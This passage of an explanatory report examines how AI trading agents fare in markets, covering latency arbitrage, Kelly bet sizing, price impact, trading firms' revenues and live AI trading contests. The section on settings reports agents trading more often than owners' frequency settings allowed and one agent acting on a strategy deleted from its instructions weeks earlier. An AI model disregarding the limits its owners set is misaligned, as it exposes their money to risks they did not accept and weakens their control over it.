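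Expertise is the barrier that AI seems most likely to lower. HFT firms guard their methods as trade secrets, and employees often sign agreements that stop them from taking what they know to a competitor. A model that could write equally fast code would give outsiders some of that knowledge. But the established firms can use the same model, and they already have the data feeds and the space in the data centre. If every firm's code becomes a microsecond faster, the same firms will still be the fastest, and the profit from being fastest won't change.

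An AI agent that trades through an ordinary brokerage account is more likely to lose money to latency arbitrage than to profit from it. If it leaves an offer in the order book while it reads the news, a faster firm can trade against that offer before the agent finishes reading. The agent can avoid this by trading only against other people's offers, but it then pays a spread that market makers have widened to cover their own losses to faster firms. The extra cost is only about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, so it would rarely make a good strategy unprofitable.

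Speed matters much less when prices take hours to adjust. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy waited for the market to open before trading on overnight headlines, so reading them a few seconds late would have made no difference. Speed could matter more as more traders use language models. Once many firms can interpret a complicated headline within a second of its release, most of the profit goes to whoever trades on it first.

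### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges use frequent batch auctions instead of processing orders one at a time. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price that balances supply and demand.

In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have thousands of microseconds to cancel its $50.02 offer before the next auction. A rival 10 microseconds faster would benefit only if the futures price jumped in the last 10 microseconds of the period, which would happen about once in 10,000 jumps. Even then, the four snipers would all be bidding for the same 1,000 shares in the same auction, where a faster connection would no longer help them. They would outbid one another until the price reached about $50.10, so the market maker would sell at a fair price and lose nothing.

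A speed bump is a smaller change that delays some messages to the exchange. An equal delay for everyone would leave the order of arrival unchanged, so the delay has to favour the trader whose price is stale. The exchange can, for example, delay orders that trade against existing offers but let cancellations through immediately. With a delay of three thousandths of a second, the market maker in the example would cancel its offer before the snipers' orders arrived, even if it was much slower than they were.

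The US exchange IEX instead delays incoming orders and cancellations alike by 350 microseconds, but not its own updates to "pegged" orders, whose prices automatically follow the best prices on other exchanges. By the time a sniper's order arrives, IEX has already moved the pegged order to the new price. Ordinary fixed-price orders do not get this protection.

Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that removing latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Investors in the London data paid an average spread of 3.17 basis points, measured from the midpoint. Race profits amounted to 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races, or 17% of that spread, and market makers would no longer need to recover that money. Stricter and looser definitions of a race give estimates from 7% to 42%.

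The calculation assumes that competition would force market makers to pass on the whole saving. A spread that is already one tick wide can't narrow, so investors would instead benefit from larger offers at the same price. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that larger offers would also make markets less vulnerable to "mini flash crashes", in which a price collapses and recovers almost immediately.

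Romero reports that defenders of HFT say it already makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. Aquilina and his co-authors agree that the change from human to electronic trading reduced costs overall, and they think ordinary households need not worry about a charge of half a basis point. But batch auctions would still allow automated market making, so the benefits of automation are not a strong argument for keeping the races.

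The objections to particular designs are more persuasive. Batch auctions make everyone wait, and a trader who needs to buy a share and sell a related future at the same moment may complete only one of the trades. A speed bump that exempts cancellations lets market makers advertise prices they may not honour. If an investor splits a large purchase among several exchanges, the offers on the slow exchange could disappear as soon as the first part goes through elsewhere.

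Exchanges also have a financial reason to resist changes that would make speed worthless. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, exchanges make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees. An exchange that made such a change would lose customers for its fastest connections, and HFT firms might move to a competitor.

Many stock exchanges use batch auctions to set opening and closing prices, but far fewer use them in between. Cboe's European exchange introduced auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second in 2015, alongside continuous trading. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading.

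Regulators have treated speed bumps case by case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved IEX, with its delay, as an exchange in 2016. In 2020, it rejected a plan by another exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay only the orders that trade against existing offers, because Cboe had not shown that the plan was free of unfair discrimination. A year earlier, the US futures regulator had allowed ICE Futures to introduce a similar delay for gold and silver contracts.

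Wider use of either design would help an AI agent that analyses information well but slowly. The agent could leave offers in the order book with less risk of losing money to a faster machine, and it would need less expensive equipment to compete.

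## How far trading profits can compound

Even a small edge could make an agent rich if it could keep reinvesting its profits at the same rate. How fast the money grows depends on how much the agent bets each time.

### How much to bet

Suppose an agent knows that an event has a 60% chance of happening, but the market prices it at 50%. The agent can spend 50 cents on a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Similar opportunities on unrelated events keep arriving.

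Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but a single loss takes all the agent's money, and its chance of winning ten times in a row is only 0.6%. Small bets are safe but grow wealth slowly. *The Kelly Criterion*, a page on a Stanford University website, gives the example of a coin with the same odds, where a gambler who starts with $100 and bets $1 on each of 300 tosses can expect to gain $60.

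Kelly sizing means choosing each bet to maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth. If the agent bets a fraction *f* of its money, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets it wins 60% of the time, so its growth rate per bet is

*g* = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

This is largest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. If the agent bets a fifth of its money each time, its money grows by about 2% per bet and doubles about every 34 bets. The gambler with $100 would typically have about $42,000 after 300 tosses.

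For an event with true probability *p* that trades at price *q*, the best fraction is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), and the growth rate is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives tips over a noisy communication line. He showed that when the odds are fair, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the line transmits information. Learning that a 50% event is really a 60% event provides about 0.03 bits, while learning the outcome for certain provides one bit, enough to double the gambler's money with every bet.

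Thorp (1997), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, applies the rule to investing, where returns can take many values. Suppose a strategy beats the risk-free rate by *μ* a year, with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the agent invests *f* times its wealth in it. If the agent can adjust its position continuously and prices never jump, its wealth grows faster than the risk-free rate by

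*g* = *fμ* − ½*f*²*σ*².

The second term appears because losses reduce growth more than equal gains increase it. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves an investor down 1%. The position that maximizes growth is *f* = *μ*/*σ*², which gives a growth rate of *μ*²/(2*σ*²), or half the square of the Sharpe ratio.

### The naive projection

Turning $10,000 into $1 billion means multiplying it by 100,000. At a growth rate of ½*S*² a year, ignoring interest, that takes 23/*S*² years.

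| Sharpe ratio | Growth in a typical year | Time from $10,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 times | 92 years |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 23 years |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 90 times | 2.6 years |
| 4.3 | 10,000 times | 15 months |

The last row is the Sharpe ratio that Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found for the median HFT firm in S&P 500 futures. At that rate, a firm with $10 million would have made about $100 billion in a year. No firm did, so something must prevent firms from maintaining such a high Sharpe ratio as their capital grows.

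Borrowing limits are one obstacle. If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 has an annual standard deviation of 20%, the Kelly rule calls for positions worth ten times the agent's own money. A 10% fall in the value of those positions before the agent could adjust would wipe it out, and few lenders would allow a $10,000 account to take that risk. If the agent can borrow only enough to hold positions worth twice its own money, growing from $10,000 to $1 billion takes 16 years instead of six, and without borrowing it takes 30.

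These calculations also ignore price impact.

### Price impact and capacity

In Kyle's model, price impact is proportional to the size of the order. Data on real orders usually fit a square-root law better. If a trader buys an amount *Q* in a market where the daily volume is *V* and the daily standard deviation of returns is *σ*, the price moves by roughly

*σ*√(*Q*/*V*),

multiplied by a constant close to one. An order a hundred times as large therefore moves the price ten times as far. The law applies to the whole of what the trader buys, so splitting a purchase into hundreds of small orders does not avoid it.

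Researchers have long disagreed about whether the exponent is one half for every share or varies between shares. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Their results for all the exchange's liquid shares support a universal exponent of about one half.

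Suppose an agent has an edge of 0.30% before costs, in a share with a daily standard deviation of 2% and $100 million of daily trading. If the square-root formula gives the average cost of its order, and getting out of the position costs nothing, the agent's expected profit is

*Q* × (0.30% − 2% × √(*Q*/$100 million)).

| Size of trade | Cost of price impact | Edge left | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
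| $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.28% | $28 |
| $100,000 | 0.06% | 0.24% | $237 |
| $1 million | 0.20% | 0.10% | $1,000 |
| $2 million | 0.28% | 0.02% | $343 |
| $2.25 million | 0.30% | 0 | $0 |
| $5 million | 0.45% | −0.15% | −$7,361 |

The most profitable trade is $1 million, or 1% of the day's volume. At that size, price impact takes two-thirds of the edge and leaves the agent $1,000 a day. If closing the position costs as much as opening it, the most profitable trade falls to $250,000 and the profit to $250 a day.

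An agent that starts with $10,000 and makes one such trade a day, with no exit costs and average luck, would take about nine years to reach $1 million. From then on, it would make about $252,000 a year however much money it had, which is a 25% return on $1 million but 0.25% on $100 million. At that rate, it would need almost 4,000 more years to reach $1 billion.

To keep growing, the agent must find more markets. Under the square-root law, the maximum profit is proportional to a market's volume, so a share with $1 million of daily trading would bring in $10 a day. A thousand such shares would earn as much as ten shares with $100 million of daily trading each. To make $1 billion a year, the agent would need the same edge in markets whose combined daily trading is about $400 billion.

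An AI agent can study thousands of small markets cheaply, but it needs a separate edge in each. If a hundred markets each offer a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 and their returns are uncorrelated, trading all of them gives a ratio of 2. If each pair of returns instead has a correlation of 0.01, the ratio is only 1.4, and adding more markets can never raise it above 2. Strategies that rely on one model's reading of the news are likely to share some mistakes.

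Profit grows faster than the edge. Doubling the edge makes the most profitable trade four times as large and doubles the profit per dollar traded, so daily profit rises eightfold, from $1,000 to $8,000. If rivals take half the original edge, daily profit falls from $1,000 to $125.

### Betting too much

An agent must estimate its own edge, and overestimating it can be ruinous. Suppose the agent with the 60% event believes the chance is 75%. Under the Kelly rule, it would then bet half its money each time. If it wins 60 of its first 100 bets, the expected number, its $10,000 shrinks to $334. With the correct estimate, it would have had about $75,000.

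Each bet still has an expected gain of 10% of the agent's wealth, so the average across a large enough number of such agents would be about $138 million after 100 bets. A few extremely lucky agents would account for nearly all of that average, while most would have lost almost everything. If many people launch overconfident trading agents, the lucky ones will therefore be the ones that attract attention.

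In the continuous version of the Kelly model, an agent that takes twice the Kelly position has no long-run growth above the risk-free rate, and with a larger position its wealth shrinks relative to cash. An agent can easily make this mistake by overestimating its edge. With a true Sharpe ratio of 1, it needs about four years of results to be reasonably confident that it has any edge, and by then its oversized positions may already have ruined it.

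Even if it sizes its positions correctly, an agent that follows the Kelly rule has a 50% chance, in the continuous model, of losing half its starting money at some point. A higher Sharpe ratio doesn't reduce this chance, because it leads the agent to take larger positions. Many investors therefore bet half the Kelly amount, which gives three-quarters of the growth and reduces the chance of ever losing half to one in eight.

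Borrowing can quickly lead to large losses, even for a successful investor. The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which invested heavily in AI-related companies, lost 67% in July 2026, according to PPC Land. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the fund faced margin calls (lenders' demands for more cash or collateral) and sold a large part of its public share portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. One month can't show whether the fund had overestimated its edge. But an investor who loses 67% must roughly triple what remains to recover, and a forced sale makes that less likely.

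### Do the best forecasters end up with the money?

According to the market selection hypothesis in economics, wealth moves over time from traders with less accurate beliefs to traders with more accurate ones, until the accurate traders set prices.

Suppose only two traders bet on a series of unrelated events, each of which has a 60% chance of happening. An AI agent with $10,000 knows this. Its rival has $990,000 and believes the chance is 50%. Both use Kelly sizing, so the price that balances their bets is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, which starts at 50.1%.

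The ratio of the agent's wealth to its rival's rises by a fifth each time an event happens (0.6/0.5 = 1.2) and falls by a fifth each time it doesn't (0.4/0.5 = 0.8). On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.02 per event, which is the growth rate from the Kelly calculation. After about 230 events, the agent typically has half of the $1 million and the price is 55%. After about 460, it typically has 99% of the money and the price is almost 60%. Its wealth can barely grow further because its rival has almost no money left.

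The transfer is much slower against a good forecaster. If the rival believes the chance is 58%, the agent needs about 5,600 events to win half the money, which would take about 15 years at one event a day.

Whether the result holds more generally depends on how traders save and bet. Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) showed that accurate beliefs are not enough if a trader bets badly. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance and the true chance is 60%. Over many bets, an agent that knows the true chance but bets half its money each time will see its capital shrink, while one that believes the chance is 58% and follows the Kelly rule will see its capital grow by 1.9% per bet.

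Alvaro Sandroni reached a more favourable conclusion in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). In his model, traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. If traders are equally patient and can trade contracts on every possible outcome, those with accurate beliefs survive and those with inaccurate beliefs lose their wealth, whatever their attitudes to risk.

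Both conditions matter. In the example, the agent gains about 2% on its rival per event, so if its owner withdraws 3% of its money each time and the rival withdraws nothing, the agent falls behind even though its forecasts are better. An accurate but impatient trader can lose out the same way. Blume and Easley found in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that selection can also fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't bet on every outcome. An agent can't profit from knowing a company's prospects if nobody offers a contract that depends on them.

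Real markets also differ from these models because new noise traders keep arriving with wages and savings, so inaccurate traders never disappear. An agent's forecasts may also stop being accurate before it has gained much wealth, because the world changes or its rivals improve. The theory makes it plausible that AI systems with consistently better forecasts would gain a growing share of trading wealth, but the process could take decades, and their owners could spend the gains.

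### Medallion

The most successful example of compounding through better predictions is probably Medallion, a fund run by the US firm Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that the fund's computer-driven trading returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, and 39% after fees. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020) that $100 invested at the start would have grown to $398.7 million before fees if every gain had been reinvested.

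Nobody could have reinvested every gain on a large scale. Medallion began with about $20 million, which would have grown to about $80 trillion at that rate. Its actual trading profits over the 31 years were a little over $100 billion. Renaissance stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the existing outsiders' money by 2005. Once the fund reached its capacity, Renaissance kept it at around $10 billion by paying out profits to its owners, so it effectively stopped compounding.

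Renaissance also ran funds for outsiders, which held shares for longer and could therefore manage more money, but their returns were much lower. In 2020, Medallion gained about 76% before fees, while the largest of the outside funds lost about a fifth. Even with much of the same expertise, Renaissance could not reproduce Medallion's returns in strategies that could manage more money.

Medallion had an advantage in borrowing as well as in prediction. A US Senate investigation in 2014 found that Renaissance had used option contracts with two banks to hold positions worth up to 20 times the money it put up, compared with about twice in an ordinary brokerage account. An agent with equally good predictions but ordinary borrowing limits would have made much less.

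### The largest trading firms

Three private firms now make far more from trading each year than Medallion ever did. Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading are market makers that also trade on their own predictions. Their combined trading revenue was more than $60 billion in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Jane Street earned $39.6 billion of this with only 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Citadel Securities earned $12.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026), which leaves at least $8 billion for Hudson River.

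All three set records in 2026. The quarterly figures for Jane Street come from Sen, a Reuters journalist, and those for Citadel Securities from Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

| Firm | Revenue in 2025 | Quarter of 2026 | Revenue in that quarter | Profit in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | January to March | $16.1 billion | $10.3 billion |
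| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | April to June | $7.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | Over $8 billion | April to June | $11.4 billion | $7.4 billion |

Hudson River had about $20 billion of trading capital at the end of March (Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue*). Its profit over the next three months was therefore more than a third of its capital. Jane Street's owners had $21.3 billion invested in it when it reported its 2023 results (The Star, *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul*, 2024). This rose by 40% in 2024 to $29.9 billion (The DESK, *Jane Street issues US$1.35 billion bond*). At 40% a year, $10,000 would take 34 years to become $1 billion.

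These firms show that trading wealth can keep growing well beyond Medallion's $10 billion if it is spread across enough markets and kinds of business. Hudson River, for example, has added strategies with longer holding periods to its original high-frequency trading. But much of the firms' revenue comes from sources other than knowing more than other traders.

Some of Jane Street's revenue comes from gains on long-term investments, including stakes in Anthropic and the computing company CoreWeave. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by eFinancialCareers, Jane Street put $2.5 billion into Situational Awareness, and the stake grew to $10 billion before losing up to $7 billion in July. That was nearly half of the firm's $15 billion loss for the month, its first monthly loss in about a decade. Even so, Doherty and colleagues report that the firm's trading revenue for the year was above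 $40 billion by mid-August. They also quote an internal note in which a partner, Turner Batty, wrote that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever".

The firms also pay heavily for expertise. Jane Street's average pay in 2025 was $2.7 million per employee (McMurray 2026, *Jane Street's UK pay*). For 3,500 employees, that comes to about $9.5 billion, or almost a quarter of revenue. An AI agent that could do the same work would have a large cost advantage until its rivals had similar agents.

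Credit is harder for an agent to obtain. In August 2026, Jane Street issued $14.6 billion of bonds at interest rates between 7.3% and 8.1%, according to The DESK's *Jane Street launches giant bond issuance* (2026). About $11 billion replaced older debt, and some of the rest could go towards trading capital. The bonds cost more than $1 billion a year in interest, so the borrowing is worthwhile only if the firm can earn more than that on the money. S&P Global based its credit rating of the bonds partly on Jane Street's long record of profits. A new agent would have no such record, and lenders would also need to know which person or company owed them the money.

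Market makers also benefit from steady access to customers' orders. Global Trading's *Options on a high* reports that Citadel Securities was paying retail brokers about $100 million for options orders, with Robinhood receiving the most. Retail customers rarely know more than the market maker, so their orders resemble the noise trading in Kyle's model and are safer to fill than a hedge fund's. Better forecasts help a firm set prices, but to win these orders it needs licences, enough capital to satisfy the brokers, and systems that can fill millions of orders reliably.

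None of these figures separates profits earned through better information from other trading profits, but the sudden growth in 2026 suggests that the other profits are substantial. Citadel Securities' second-quarter revenue was more than three times its level a year earlier, and Hudson River's was more than four times. Neither firm's forecasts are likely to have improved that much in a year. Markets were unusually volatile because of the war in Iran and sharp swings in AI shares, and firms that already had customer connections and available capital could profit from the extra trading immediately.

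## What AI agents have earned trading stocks, currencies and crypto

The accounts of large trading firms show what people, software and capital earn together. Since late 2025, researchers and companies have run public trials in which AI agents make every trading decision. Most of these agents have lost money or earned less than they would have by holding the same assets.

### Contests between models

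On 18 October 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency without human input. The contest, Alpha Arena, lasted 17 days, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. The results below come from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

| Model | Profit or loss |
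|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

Together, the six models lost 28% of their money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted. His figures differ by up to about $1,300 for the losing models, but the winners are the same and GPT-5 is still last.

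Both winners had doubled their money by 27 October, then lost most of the gain in the final week. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, about two-fifths of its profit before fees. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees. Nof1 said that in early runs, the agents traded too often for tiny gains, which the fees then erased.

This season could not test whether the models were good at reading news. Nof1 explains in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it gave them all the same prompt and only numerical market data. Small changes to the prompt affected the results. Azhang later told the press that language models handle such series of numbers badly.

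Nof1 then ran a season with US shares, numbered 1.5, from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Eight models took part, according to CYSF's *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that uses the contest's data. AIgazine reported that Grok 4.20 won with a gain of 12.11% and that most of the others lost money. One Grok account reached $14,673. But the contest used a total of $320,000, or about 32 accounts of $10,000, and the best of 32 accounts can look impressive even if none of the models has any skill. Qwen3 Max, which had won the first season, was down about 40% in a tally made after this one ended. Sina's review of 27 November 2026, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？*, covers only these two seasons.

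The University of Hong Kong's business school began a similar trial with currencies in April 2026. It gave ten models $100,000 each, with the same tools and leverage settings, to trade major currency pairs, the S&P index and precious metals. After six weeks, the results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, according to the school's announcement, *Testing AI in the Real World*. Kimi and Seed also did well, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude and MiniMax lost money. The announcement is inconsistent about the winner, since one passage describes Kimi's return as the strongest. It also doesn't specify whether the accounts held real money.

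DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades in the six weeks, while the three most profitable models each made 500 to 800. DeepSeek came last in Hong Kong after coming second in Alpha Arena's first season, although the two trials used different versions of the model.

### Two fleets of trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger record, covering two systems that their own laboratory, DX Research Group, built and ran. The laboratory would presumably have preferred to report profits, which makes its mostly unfavourable findings more credible.

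In the first system, DX Terminal Pro, customers deposited real ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in 3,505 accounts called vaults. From 26 February to 18 March 2026, an agent in each vault decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. All the agents ran the same model, Qwen3-235B, and chose among 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mostly on their popularity.

After 21 days, 16.2% of the vaults had made a profit, and the median vault returned 49% of the money put into it. Customers as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so some vaults must have done far better than the median.

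The game's rules made profit difficult. Every trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought and later sold a token lost about 4.6% to fees. An agent that did this 15 times with its whole balance would lose half its money even if prices never moved. The game also periodically eliminated the weakest token.

The laboratory's next system, DXAP, had much lower fees. Between 8 June and 15 August 2026, customers created 500 to 599 agents, about 100 of which were active at a time. Nearly all the active agents ran Qwen3.7 Plus. Most had paper accounts, which start with an imaginary $10,000 and trade at live prices, but a few customers used real money.

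Barton and colleagues compared these agents with 1,961 retail traders on Hyperliquid, the exchange that supplied the prices:

| Measure | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made a profit, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Trades that bet on a rising price | About 78% | About 60% |

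The nine-point gap in win rates could easily be due to chance. The agents' figure comes from 353 trades, and if these were independent, the gap would be more than three standard errors. But trades made on the same day depend on the same market movements, and Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. After correcting for this, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors.

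The losses over a longer period are more convincing. Between 8 June and 26 July, the agents together lost $217,000, with fees standardised at 0.055% per trade. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000. Barton and colleagues also divided the agents by strategy, prompt template and starting date, and found no group with a profit distinguishable from zero.

Real accounts would probably have done worse. The simulated accounts did not include price impact or the regular funding payments that Hyperliquid's traders make to one another, and they let losses grow about twice as large as the exchange would before closing a position.

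### Why the fleets lost money

The DXAP agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. A trader with leverage of five can hold a $5,000 position with $1,000 of collateral. If the price moves against the position by nearly 20%, the collateral is almost gone and the exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, the position.

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had fluctuated over the previous day. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but the median leverage was five in every group. Under the Kelly rule (*f* = *μ*/*σ*²), positions with the same expected return would have been about 32 times smaller in the most volatile group than in the calmest. The median position was actually larger, at $5,000 compared with $3,500. The median return fell from −0.11%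 in the calmest group to −0.98% in the most volatile, and the share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

These liquidations ended only 205 of the 6,400 positions but caused 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed price trends and were set to trade at the maximum frequency accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations but only about 11% of all positions. Agents that followed trends at lower frequencies opened 411 positions, none of which were liquidated.

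The agents also kept little of their potential gains. They could have closed 43% of their positions at a profit of at least 3% within 24 hours of opening them, but they closed about half of these at a loss. The agents may simply have been betting on random movements, rather than choosing good trades and then managing them badly. A rough calculation suggests that prices moving at random, with the volatility that Barton and colleagues measured, would have reached the 3% mark about 42% of the time.

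Automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing very large losses. Barton and colleagues tested 16 exit rules, and 11 clearly did better than the agents' own decisions, but none made the fleet profitable.

Herding was most visible in DX Terminal Pro. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. The average overlap in holdings between two vaults rose from 30% to 47% over the three weeks. In Kyle's model, herding is costly even when the shared opinion is correct, because traders who act on the same information push the price against one another.

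The DXAP agents all saw the same display of nine assets, which included the three biggest gainers. Almost half of their new positions were in displayed assets, about five times as many as expected from random choice. They chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not displayed. Buying whatever is at the top of a public list gives an agent no informational advantage. Assets had typically moved about 1.4% in the direction of the bet in the four hours before an agent entered, but the movement did not continue over the next four.

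### Settings and instructions

Customers of both systems could write instructions and set sliders from one to five for risk, trading frequency and other preferences. Each step on the DXAP risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and when customers named a specific leverage, agents mostly used it. Differences between individual agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, while market conditions and recent results had little effect.

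Reasoning about the risk of liquidation did not make the agents more careful. In 45% of cases, they stated how far the price could move before liquidation, but their positions were the same size whether they stated this distance or not. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions for which they stated the distance and 1.2% of the others, perhaps because agents with aggressive strategies were more likely to state it.

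In DX Terminal Pro, customers who wrote concrete, numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as was typical. The 87 customers who used only the sliders did best, and 41% of them made a profit. These customers may have been more experienced, or their agents may have traded less and paid fewer fees, so the instructions may not explain the difference.

Settings also did not fully control the agents. DXAP agents often traded far more than their frequency slider specified if their written instructions encouraged frequent trading. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its instructions, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks after it was deleted. Owners can limit an agent more safely with rules that the software enforces on every order than with rules the agent only reads.

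Barton and colleagues also tested whether a better model would have helped. They gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models the same 416 situations from their records and compared each choice with the best one available. The three models' results were almost identical. Claude was more consistent when given the same situation again, but its decisions cost about 49 cents each, compared with two cents for Qwen3.7 Plus. At one decision an hour, Claude would cost about $350 a month, or 3.5% of a $10,000 account.

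### Studies that found profits

Three studies from 2025 reported more encouraging results, all from simulated accounts at live prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) let 21 models trade 15 large US shares for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October. All 21 made money, returning between 1.8% and 6.3%. But the S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the same dates, and only four models gained more than 5%. The study's results table does not include a market index, and the simulation charged no trading costs.

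To check whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as though each agent had made its decisions several days late. Longer delays generally reduced returns, which suggests that the agents responded to current information. But the effect in shares was tiny, and a two-day delay slightly improved the result.

In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested four agent designs with five models each in August and September 2025. The agents traded Tesla shares, shares in the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether, again without trading costs. Only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset beat buying and holding, which does not support the paper's conclusion that such agents can do so consistently. Of those 23, 16 were for BioMarin, the only asset whose price fell. Tesla rose 46.9%, while the best agent trading it made 40.8%.

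An agent's design affected its returns more than its model did. One design, which imitates a hedge fund with a team of specialised agents, had exactly the same return on a given asset whichever of the five models it used. It gained 39.7% on ether and lost 29.2% on Tesla.

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer comparison with market indexes. Six models traded US and Chinese shares from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and cryptocurrencies for two weeks in November. Three models beat a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. The fund gained 1.9%, and the best model, MiniMax-M2, gained 9.6%. None beat the index of large Shanghai companies. Only DeepSeek beat the cryptocurrency index, losing 12.2% while the index lost 14.3%.

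Fan and colleagues describe an agent that benefited from public information. On 10 October, DeepSeek found a post by President Trump that threatened large tariffs on Chinese goods. It cut technology shares from about 99% to 70% of its US portfolio, which limited its losses when the Nasdaq fell more than 3% that day. Two weeks later, it relied on a single article about the Chinese market, kept its bank and energy shares, and missed a rally.

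Other live tests have been less favourable. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents traded options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Typical returns were negative in every task. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), agents competed at trading US shares with $10,000 of simulated money each. The paper concludes that models that can explain finance well often still miss important events when they trade.

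### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

An agent with a Sharpe ratio of *S* needs about 48/*S*² months of results to show skill by the usual test of two standard errors. For example, if an agent beats its benchmark by an average of 20% a year, and the annual standard deviation of that lead is 10%, its Sharpe ratio against the benchmark is 2, so it needs 12 months.

After only six weeks, this agent's expected lead over its benchmark is 2.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.4%. About a quarter of agents this skilled would be behind their benchmark, and about a quarter of agents with no skill but equally variable returns would be ahead by 2.3% or more.

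The formula also gives the Sharpe ratio an agent would need to pass this test within each trial:

| Trial | Length | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 9.3 |
| AI-Trader, US shares | 38 days | 6.2 |
| Hong Kong currency trial | Six weeks | 5.9 |
| *When Agents Trade* | Two months | 4.9 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 4.5 |

In LiveTradeBench, the highest ratio for shares was 2.64. One agent in *When Agents Trade* had a ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, which passes the test, but holding Tesla shares over the same two months gave 6.00. The agent's ratio therefore mostly reflects Tesla's rise.

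Testing many agents makes a lucky result more likely. If 21 agents have no skill and trade independently, there is almost a 40% chance that at least one passes. A good way to check for luck is to see whether the winners keep winning. Barton and colleagues did this with the DXAP agents and found almost no correlation (0.02) between an agent's rank in one period and its rank in the next. They also ran identical agents 15 minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost $88 while the second made $21.

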